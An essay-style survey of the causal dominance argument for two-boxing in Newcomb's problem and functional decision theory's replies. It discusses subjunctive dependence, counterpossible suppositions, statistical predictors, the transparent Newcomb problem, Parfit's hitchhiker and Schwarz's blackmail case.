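# The causal dominance objection to functional decision theory's one-boxing

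## The dominance argument for taking both boxes, and functional decision theory's answer

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. Earlier, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Philosophers call the first choice one-boxing and the second two-boxing.

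The standard argument for two-boxing appeals to dominance. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject this argument in *Functional Decision Theory*. They propose a theory of rational choice whose followers one-box, and they hold that dominance cannot decide between decision theories. Their critics think an agent who gives up a sure extra $1,000 has made a mistake.

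### The payoffs and two older theories

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time in similar cases. She makes her prediction and leaves before you choose. Dollars stand for utility, the value you place on an outcome.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People have disagreed from the start about whether to take both boxes. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's account of the letters that *Scientific American* readers sent in about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The rest proposed ways to cheat or denied that such a problem or predictor was possible.

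The two standard theories of rational choice split the same way. Both rank acts by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should judge an act by how good an outcome you would expect if you learned that you do it. If you learn that you one-box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected payoff from two-boxing is only $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist one-boxes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should judge an act by what it would cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

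### When dominance reasoning works

In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be that, together with your act, determines the outcome. Here the two states are that the box is full and that the box is empty. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Choosing dominant acts is appealing because if you would prefer the same act in either state, you don't seem to need to know which state you are in.

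Stated so simply, though, the rule is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. To use made-up numbers, say passing has a utility of 100, and studying subtracts 10 but raises his chance of passing from 30% to 90%. Not studying is better by 10 whether he passes or fails, yet its expected utility is only 30, compared with 80 for studying. The student's mistake is to treat passing as settled when it depends on whether he studies.

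So dominance needs states that are independent of the acts, and the dispute is about what kind of independence is required. One candidate is probabilistic independence, which requires each state to be equally likely whichever act you perform. That would block the argument for two-boxing, since a full box is far more likely given one-boxing. Nozick set out this version in his original paper and then rejected it, and he explained why in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who didn't carry the gene. The gene also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, with or without the disease. But he reasons that choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and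 it is hard to disagree, since the man's choice is evidence about who his father was but can't change it.

Two-boxers use the other candidate, causal independence. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells count a state as independent if the agent knows that she has no causal influence over whether it obtains. One act causally dominates another if it does better in every one of a set of such states. A looser definition requires only that the act do at least as well in every state and better in some. Two-boxing meets both definitions in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky had already stated the dominance principle with this causal condition in *Timeless Decision Theory*, so the two camps agree about what the principle is.

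### The argument in premises

With the proviso in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Your choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box.
2. Whatever is in it, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.
3. If one act does better than another in every state, and the acts do not affect which state holds, you should choose it.

Therefore you should take both boxes.

Someone who accepts the dominance argument expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Nozick made this point to correct a common misreading, shared by many of the letter writers, that the two-boxer hopes to outwit the predictor.

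CDT gives the same verdict by calculation. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Since the act doesn't cause the prediction, p stays the same whichever act the agent considers.

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every probability p that the opaque box is full. An agent who is 99% sure that the box is full expects $991,000 from two-boxing and $990,000 from one-boxing. If she is instead 99% sure that it is empty, perhaps because she knows she is a two-boxer and expects the predictor to know it too, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000.

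Spencer and Wells point out that a causally dominated act can never maximise expected utility as CDT calculates it, so anyone who accepts CDT must accept the dominance principle. But a person could accept the principle without accepting CDT, since it gives no guidance when no act is best in every state and requires no view about how to calculate expected utility. Many two-boxers therefore regard the dominance argument as an independent argument for taking both boxes.

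Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think the causal dominance principle is false. They start from a case in which you may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people has put $100 in box B if she expected you to take A, and $100 in box A if she expected you to take B. If she expected you to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so CDT must assign at least one of them an expected value of $50 or more, and it never favours the envelope. Spencer and Wells judge that the envelope is the only rational choice, and they rework cases of this kind into direct counterexamples to causal dominance. They then defend two-boxing from a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to the actual value of the options. Their counterexamples give one-boxers only limited support, because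 it is much easier to show that the dominance principle has exceptions than to show that Newcomb's problem is one of them.

### How functional decision theory reaches one-boxing

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision function, the rule she carries out to get from her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this rule as a mathematical function. A causal decision theorist looks for the act that would have the best results, while a functional decision theorist looks for the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. Her own movements depend on it, and they argue that the prediction of anyone who has accurately worked out what the function will do depends on it too, a relation they call subjunctive dependence.

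Yudkowsky and Soares give the CDT and FDT agents a model of the situation, a network of variables with arrows showing what depends on what. To evaluate an option, an agent sets one variable directly, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act. The contents of the box are not downstream of that variable, so their probability remains p. The FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function, which has arrows leading to both the act and the prediction.

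If the FDT agent sets her decision function's output to one-boxing, the probability of a full box becomes 0.99, and the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she sets it to two-boxing, the probability drops to 0.01, and the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but the EDT agent relies only on the correlation between acts and contents, while the FDT agent relies on a claim about why they are correlated.

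A functional decision theorist agrees that her choice doesn't cause anything in the predictor's past, and she can accept the first premise of the dominance argument as a statement about causes. Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, doesn't take the extra $1,000 even though she knows that she one-boxes and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. When Fiona imagines two-boxing, she imagines her decision function giving a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. Her confidence that the box is full depends on her function's output being one-boxing, so she doesn't carry it over to a scenario where the output is different.

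### The "Aside on Dominance"

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in a short passage headed "An Aside on Dominance". The causal decision theorist compares acts while holding constant everything except the act's effects. They think this means imagining that your body does something different while your decision function behaves just as before. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159, although the sum is still 7336. Reasoning from that supposition, they argue, ignores the fact that the calculator is adding the two numbers.

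Functional decision theory (FDT) rejects the dominance principle itself, because it holds that causal independence is not enough to justify treating the contents of the box as fixed while you compare outputs. The contents are causally independent of your act, but they still depend on the output of your decision function. According to FDT, the two-boxer repeats the student's mistake of treating as settled something that varies with what he is deciding.

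Yudkowsky and Soares then offer their own dominance principle, based on FDT. One act dominates another in this sense if switching the function's output from the second to the first is sometimes better and never worse, with all the relevant subjunctive dependencies held constant. In Newcomb's problem, the match between prediction and act stays constant, so they argue that switching from one box to two leaves you worse off. They add that EDT has its own version, on which one act "dominates" another if its expected utility, given the news that you perform it, is higher. They conclude that every expected utility theory comes with a notion of dominance, and that appealing to any one of these notions assumes the theory behind it. They hold that a better test is how much utility each theory's followers tend to achieve, but that is a separate argument with its own difficulties.

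This answer weakens the claim that the dominance principle is a neutral starting point. Nozick's case of the two possible fathers shows that probabilistic independence is the wrong requirement, but it cannot settle what the right one is. The man's parentage does not depend causally on his choice, and it does not depend on the output of his decision function either, since the gene involves no prediction of what he will decide. A causal decision theorist and a functional decision theorist can therefore both recommend that he go to graduate school. Nozick himself cautioned that a clear verdict in one case is not enough to force the same verdict in a similar but harder case, and the presence of a predictor is the sort of difference he had in mind.

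The claim that dominance is "merely a restatement" of CDT's method goes too far. The principle is weaker than CDT, and people who have never heard of CDT find it compelling. The evidential version of "dominance" is also a poor parallel, because it compares two averages instead of comparing acts state by state. If any ranking of acts may count as dominance, then every theory trivially has a dominance principle.

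### Sorting the states by whether the predictor is right

FDT's own version runs into a related difficulty, which appears when we divide the possibilities by whether the predictor was right rather than by whether the box is full. Nozick also printed the table for this division in Gardner's column.

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

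Now neither act dominates. One-boxing is $999,000 better if the predictor is right, and two-boxing is $1,001,000 better if she is wrong.

The causalist can still appeal to dominance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dominance settles a problem if it applies to at least one accurate representation of it, and it applies to the table with the full and empty box. The causalist also has a reason to distrust the new columns, which separate right predictions from wrong ones. With the box's contents fixed, changing your act turns a right prediction into a wrong one, so you influence which column you are in. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, however, the predictor has a 99% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the function's output. An FDT agent can therefore hold fixed whether the prediction is right, but not whether the box is full.

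But one-boxing doesn't win in every one of those states. It wins on average, by $990,000 to $11,000, and its average stays higher as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, the cutoff that many of Nozick's correspondents worked out. Strict dominance, by contrast, fails if there is any chance of error. So when Yudkowsky and Soares write that switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off, this is true in expectation but doesn't meet their own standard of "sometimes better (and never worse)". The right-hand column disappears, leaving $1,000,000 against $1,000, only if the predictor cannot err.

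A functional decision theorist can resist the two-boxer without a rival dominance argument, because she only has to deny that the contents of the box are a legitimate set of states. Still, the two sides are not evenly matched on this point. Against a 99% predictor, the two-boxer's argument needs no probabilities, while the one-boxer relies on an expected utility calculation, which does.

### Does the causalist imagine something impossible?

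Yudkowsky and Soares develop the calculator comparison further in a later section of their paper, "Impossible Interventions". Carl, their CDT agent, takes both boxes against a perfect predictor and gets $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only one box, he says he would have left with nothing. He is imagining that a predictor known to be perfect would have been wrong about this very choice.

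In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), an edited version of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine something impossible by changing the act while holding the decision function fixed. When they consider what would happen if you took one box, he argues, they suppose that your decision function outputs one-boxing and that you act accordingly. They hold the prediction fixed because it lies in the past. If the box is empty, the predictor made a mistake, as predictors sometimes do. Schwarz adds that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only Judea Pearl's formulation of causal decision theory and ignore almost all the more detailed ones. He thinks that even Pearl's plausibly needs no impossible suppositions to evaluate an ordinary option.

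This reply seems to me good against a 99% predictor, or at least good enough to show that "impossible" is the wrong word, since 1% of one-boxers do open an empty box. A better comparison would be two calculators working on the same sum, one of which has malfunctioned. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that a cosmic ray might cause such a malfunction.

A weaker form of their complaint survives. A CDT agent who expects to two-box is 99% sure that the box is empty. She keeps that credence when she evaluates one-boxing, so she assumes that if she one-boxed, a predictor with a 99% success rate would almost certainly have been wrong. The causalist will say that this is correct, because the prediction is already made and she cannot change it, however unlikely an error is. The functional decision theorist will say that she is ignoring what she knows about the predictor when it is relevant to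 her choice.

Schwarz's reply has more difficulty with a perfect predictor, and much depends on what "perfect" means. If she never makes a mistake but could, we can still coherently suppose that she made one. If she cannot make one, no agent could one-box and find the box empty. Some causalists still defend taking both boxes even when the prediction is certain to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel, who argued that the one-boxer is then certain of his million but would still have done better to take both boxes. This comparison holds the prediction fixed while changing the choice, and whether it may do so depends on how the prediction is connected to the decision.

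## Whether the prediction depends on the decision

A functional decision theorist doesn't treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed, because she thinks the prediction depends on the output of her decision function. If the prediction doesn't depend on that output, she has no answer to the two-boxer, and by her own theory she should take both boxes. So she needs to say what this dependence is and which predictors it applies to.

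### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. They extend the idea to a predictor who accurately represents the function, whether in her head, on scratch paper or in a computer simulation.

Two working calculators will show the same answer to the same sum, even if humans built one and aliens on the far side of the universe built the other, so their agreement doesn't depend on a shared history. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Ben Levinstein say that such systems give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". A chance of malfunction weakens the link between their outputs without removing it.

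Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. Her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

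### The formula and the missing arrow

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two similar formulas.

- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E(V) is the expected value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P gives her probabilities, and G is her graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks the variable that the agent sets directly. The CDT agent sets ACT, her physical movement, and the FDT agent sets the output of her decision function for the inputs P, G and x. The observation x has also moved inside the function, but this makes no difference while the box is opaque.

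The formula yields one-boxing only if G contains an arrow from the function's output to the prediction, and it includes no rule for when to draw one. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that gives, for any logical sentence, what the world would be like if that sentence were true. Nobody knows how to define one, so they make the graph an input instead. They point out that CDT also takes its graph as given. But they admit that Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, and that no one has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

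### Why a functional decision theorist smokes

The smoking lesion problem lacks that arrow. In its imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer, while people without it get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking is better by $1,000 whether or not she will get cancer, just as two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether or not the box is full. Causal decision theorists therefore smoke for the same reason they take both boxes. On a simple application of EDT, the agent should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

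The FDT agent smokes. The lesion doesn't compute or model her decision function, so her graph has an arrow from the function to her act but none from the function to the cancer. She therefore holds the probability of cancer fixed and accepts the causalist's dominance reasoning.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's full model, the lesion changes what the agent wants, and she can't tell which desires she has. If she has the lesion, the function she is evaluating controls her act, and smoking gains her $1,000. If she doesn't, a function with different preferences controls her act, and the output she is considering has no effect. Smoking is better in one state and no worse in the other, so it meets their definition of dominance, unlike one-boxing against a 99% accurate predictor.

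Defenders of functional decision theory support the distinction between lesions and predictors with an argument about commitments. A CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-box before the predictor made her prediction, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. The two problems differ, but a causalist can explain the difference without subjunctive dependence, because the early commitment would cause the prediction and the later choice doesn't.

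### Supposing something about the function

Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two different suppositions. Say the opaque box is in fact empty, and nothing you do affects what is in it. By the normal rules of English, if you took only that box, you would get nothing. Schwarz grants that with a very reliable predictor there is also a "backtracking" reading, on which we reason from your act back to the prediction and conclude that you would get a million. But he thinks the ordinary reading is more natural, and that the long-run winnings of one-boxers are no evidence about what an English sentence means.

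He adds that many causal decision theorists already define the value of an act by what would happen if you chose it. If FDT disagreed with them only about what would happen, it would be a version of CDT. So he advises Yudkowsky and Soares to say that the agent supposes that the FDT function outputs one-boxing in this problem, and to drop their claims about what would happen if she performed the act. This is good advice, because a functional decision theorist can then accept what the two-boxer says about the empty box and deny that it should guide the agent's choice.

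The revised supposition is also problematic because it can be logically impossible. A function's output is logically necessary, so if FDT outputs one-boxing here, supposing that it outputs two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call this a counterpossible supposition. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that by this standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

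The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition, yet basic arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false. Her probabilities are then incoherent, because she is certain of some axioms and also of something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from constraints on preference and belief, extends to FDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. He also asks how much else changes along with the function's output. If its answers to other problems change too, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

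Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of counterpossibles the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions about predictors. The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function will output, but it fits Fiona less well, because she is almost certain that she one-boxes and still has to imagine two-boxing.

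Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, answered the worry about probabilities in comments on a 2019 critique by the philosopher Will MacAskill. He appealed to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without being certain of everything that known facts entail, but conceded that so far it had produced only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities. He wrote that the difficulty of saying what logical counterfactuals are was so serious that he would consider it damning if some other approach could avoid it. He argued that none could, because physics is mathematics and CDT's suppositions must therefore be mathematical too. He withdrew that argument after another commenter objected that physical systems have well-defined causal counterfactuals.

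It may be possible to avoid impossible suppositions in Newcomb's problem. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) add a variable for the agent's decision rule and let the predictor's method depend on it. The FDT agent then intervenes on the rule instead of the act. If she had followed a different rule when the predictor examined her, the prediction would have been different, and that supposition is not impossible. A causal decision theorist accepts all of this but replies that she can no longer choose which rule she had then. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this reply by having her ask what her function outputs, which she is still working out, but this brings back the impossible suppositions.

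### Predictors who go by statistics

Even with a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, FDT supports one-boxing only if the prediction comes from something that tracks the agent's decision function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor needn't model the agent's reasoning. The predictor could rely on nationality, for example, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Under FDT, the match between act and prediction should then count as mere correlation, and the agent should two-box. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's method.

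Several commenters replied that two-boxing is right in this case. If nationality alone settles the prediction, an English participant finds the box empty whatever she does, and one-boxing only costs her $1,000. One of them suggested that even EDT might agree, since for someone who knows she is English, one-boxing is not evidence that the box is full. Demski was less comfortable, sharing the intuition that FDT two-boxes more often than its supporters would like, but he doubted that one-boxing was right against such weak prediction methods.

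In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) constructs cases in which the participant can't discount the correlation so easily. In one, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town, and they differ in religion, reading, diet and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The participant knows too little about the pattern to tell how it applies to them, so their choice remains evidence about the box.

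Neal thinks you should still take both boxes. He argues that if you knew exactly how the predictor's information was connected with your choice, you would see that two-boxing was better. Since this is true for every possible connection, he thinks you should also two-box when you don't know which one is real. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this kind of argument. He thinks you face a different problem once you learn the connection, because your act is then no longer evidence about what is in the box.

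To strengthen the causal intuition, Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people do. You know that 80% of people choose the same way, but not which way. If you regard yourself as typical, one-boxing makes you 80% confident that the box is full. But either everyone's box contains $1 million or no one's does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Only a committed evidentialist seems to have a reason to take one box here.

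Neal isn't sure what an FDT agent should do when the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people. If she two-boxes, FDT loses its claimed advantage over CDT in these cases, since one-boxers will on average be richer than she is. If she one-boxes, she must be imagining that the people who supplied the statistics would have chosen differently along with her, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Two-boxing seems the more faithful reading of FDT. On that reading, FDT disagrees with CDT about far fewer Newcomb problems than its reputation for solving them would suggest.

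### From lesion to predictor by small steps

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. If a physical process causes both a tendency to one-box and money in the box, FDT recommends two-boxing. If someone instead inspects that process and fills the box when it will make you one-box, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing, although the only change is that the causal path now runs through a person. That person could be more or less sophisticated, and somewhere in that range a tiny change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

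Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's research, replied that a gradual change in circumstances often causes an abrupt change in a decision. If one hotel's price gradually falls below another's, at some point you switch hotels. Demski made the same point about every theory that tells you to maximise something.

This answer is incomplete. When the hotel prices cross, the two options are almost equally good, so switching between them makes little difference. If the arrow from function to prediction is either present or absent, one-boxing jumps from $1,000 worse to hundreds of thousands of dollars better. A functional decision theorist can smooth out this jump by being unsure whether the arrow is present. She might give probability d to the prediction's matching her function's output, and otherwise take the contents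 to be fixed whatever she outputs. One-boxing is then better by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is zero when d is 0.1%. Near that point the options are almost equally good, as with the hotels. But she is now assigning a probability to a fact about dependence, and MacAskill doubts that there is any such fact.

### Which algorithm is it running?

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign means what it means to us, the machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If a minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, the machine runs the same algorithm as ours. He thinks nothing in the machine determines which description is right. Likewise, he thinks nothing in you or a predictor who simulates you determines whether you both run the same algorithm.

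One commenter replied that it is enough that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent relabelling turns one's outputs into the other's. If your simulation answers in French, it says "deux boîtes" whenever you say "two boxes", and you can still work out what follows from that.

*Pragmatic FDT, and Predictors as Game Theory*, an essay from July 2026, turns this reply into a procedure. The agent starts with CDT's choice as her default. She then looks for processes that are isomorphic to her own decision-making by comparing code, feeding both processes many inputs and running randomised trials on the predictor. For each candidate, she works out which way of deciding would give the best result if the other process decided the same way, weighted by the probability that the isomorphism is real. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain. This also addresses MacAskill's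 worry that some physical process in the US economy might match her algorithm, since she knows of no way to gain from such a match.

The author grants the critics that FDT as originally stated relies on counterpossibles and an undefined notion of sameness. The new version is much clearer, but not all of its verdicts fit its own rule. For example, it usually advises two-boxing when the predictor is a perceptive human judge of character, yet with Newcomb's payoffs the rule favours one-boxing whenever the probability that her judgement follows your decision is above 0.1%. A deeper problem is the agent's assumption that choosing her own way of deciding also sets the other process's. Testing can show that two processes always agree, but a causal decision theorist accepts this and still denies that it gives her any control over the one that has already finished.

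In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) thinks that near-copies make the problem worse. A realistic predictor runs an algorithm that is similar but not identical to yours, and he sees no fact about what that algorithm would output in an impossible world where yours gave a different answer. A commenter responded that causal graphs have foundational problems too, since Pearl's definition of an intervention is somewhat circular. That is a fair point against anyone who considers causation unproblematic, but researchers can often test a causal arrow by intervening on one variable and observing another, while nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input.

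### You may be the simulation

So far the causalist has assumed that you are the person in front of the real boxes. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy, say 99.99%, only by simulating your thoughts in detail, because a stray memory or a broken pencil might change your mind. If a mind is conscious because of how it functions, the simulation is conscious too, and you cannot tell from your experience whether you are the simulation or the original.

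Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, and you want the real participant to do well in either case. If you are real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor fills the box, so one-boxing gains the real participant $1,000,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. The causal dominance principle still holds, but you can no longer use the premise that your choice has no effect on the contents of the box.

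Bentham's Bulldog rejects this argument. He says he knows he is conscious, that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't, and that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the person outside. A commenter answered that if you can tell yourself apart from the simulation, the difference may affect your choice and make the prediction unreliable. Neal accepts that a simulation with no concern for the real participant would give you no reason to one-box, but he thinks it would be bizarre for a being with almost exactly your thoughts to be so indifferent. He also concedes that uncertainty about which of the two you are might mean the case is no longer Newcomb's problem.

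If he is right, FDT is "superfluous" in the case that suits it best, because CDT gives the same advice. He leaves open whether a prediction could be too accurate to come from categories without involving a second conscious being. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor may make predictions of this kind. She can predict Fiona's choice without reproducing her stream of thought, because anyone who can follow the argument for one-boxing can see that an FDT agent will accept it. Such a predictor reasons about Fiona's decision function without creating another Fiona, so CDT and FDT still give opposite advice.

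## Dominance when the agent can see what is in the boxes

Fiona, the FDT agent, one-boxes because she treats the contents of the opaque box as depending on what her decision function outputs. This dependence is harder to accept if she can see the contents. Only one state is then left to consider, and the two-boxer can point out that Fiona can see she would get more money by taking both boxes.

### Two full boxes

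In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor is still right 99% of the time. She put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full.

A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An EDT agent also takes both, because once she knows what is in the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents. In the original problem, Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss the dominance argument as a restatement of CDT's method. But when the boxes are transparent, EDT, CDT's main rival, also recommends two-boxing. And because the agent knows the state, it no longer matters whether states must be causally or probabilistically independent of acts.

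Fiona still leaves the $1,000. In the FDT formula, what the agent observes is an input to her decision function, so when Fiona sees a full box, she is choosing the output her function gives for the input "full". She doesn't rule out the empty box, and she works out how well she would do with each output using the probabilities she had before she looked. Let q be the chance that she would two-box on seeing an empty box.

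- One-boxing when the box is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two-boxing when the box is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Anyone facing an empty box does better by taking the $1,000, so q should be 1. The totals are then $990,010 and $11,000.

The second sum shows why Fiona imagines an empty box while looking at a full one. If her function's output for "full" were two-boxing, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. Fiona would then never have received the input "full", and would have collected her $1,000 after seeing an empty box instead. Schwarz finds it very strange that FDT can judge an act entirely by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it, as it does with two-boxing here if the predictor is perfect.

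Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their conclusion is odd, but reply that CDT agents also imagine things that never happen, such as a perfect predictor making a mistake. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because the CDT agent imagines an error about a choice she hasn't made yet, while Fiona sets aside something she can already see.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and precommitment

To make one-boxing seem less strange, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she is in the city.

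Under CDT and EDT, she shouldn't pay, since paying now gains her nothing. An agent who knows that she will reason this way can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her to die. Under FDT, she should pay. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about either kind of agent, an agent who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one who wouldn't.

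Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem are equivalent. In each, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many people would pay the driver in the first problem and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying someone who saved your life, may explain the difference, and they distrust intuitions that depend on such framing.

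This is a good reason to treat the cases alike, but it isn't a reason to give up one intuition rather than the other. If paying seems right because of gratitude, an agent who cares only about her money and survival may have no reason to pay. A causal decision theorist can treat the cases alike by saying this about the driver and taking both boxes.

CDT and EDT agents who knew that a transparent Newcomb problem was coming would precommit to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning whether the box is full. This is awkward for EDT but not for CDT, because CDT agents take both boxes with or without a blindfold.

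The causal decision theorist accepts the first half of the argument and rejects the second, because only the early commitment influences the prediction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that the rational plan can therefore differ from the rational act when the time comes to carry it out. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for a way of deciding that recommends its own use. The disagreement is partly about that word, but the two sides also give opposite advice to someone who never made a commitment and now sees two full boxes.

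*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, tries to remove the disagreement. It proposes that you should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done this pays the driver and one-boxes, and nobody has to call those acts rational in themselves. The proposal should appeal to causalists, who already think such commitments are worth making. But it doesn't cover predictions made before the commitment, since nothing you do now causes those. The essay answers that nobody has been modelling people closely enough for this to matter. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't help in a thought experiment where the predictor died long ago.

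### Paying a blackmailer

Schwarz objects to FDT with a case about blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it "isn't on the table."

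He admits that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also conceded to a commenter in 2022 that an FDT agent might pay the $1 if the blackmailer were fallible enough. How fallible she must be depends on the stakes, as a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows.

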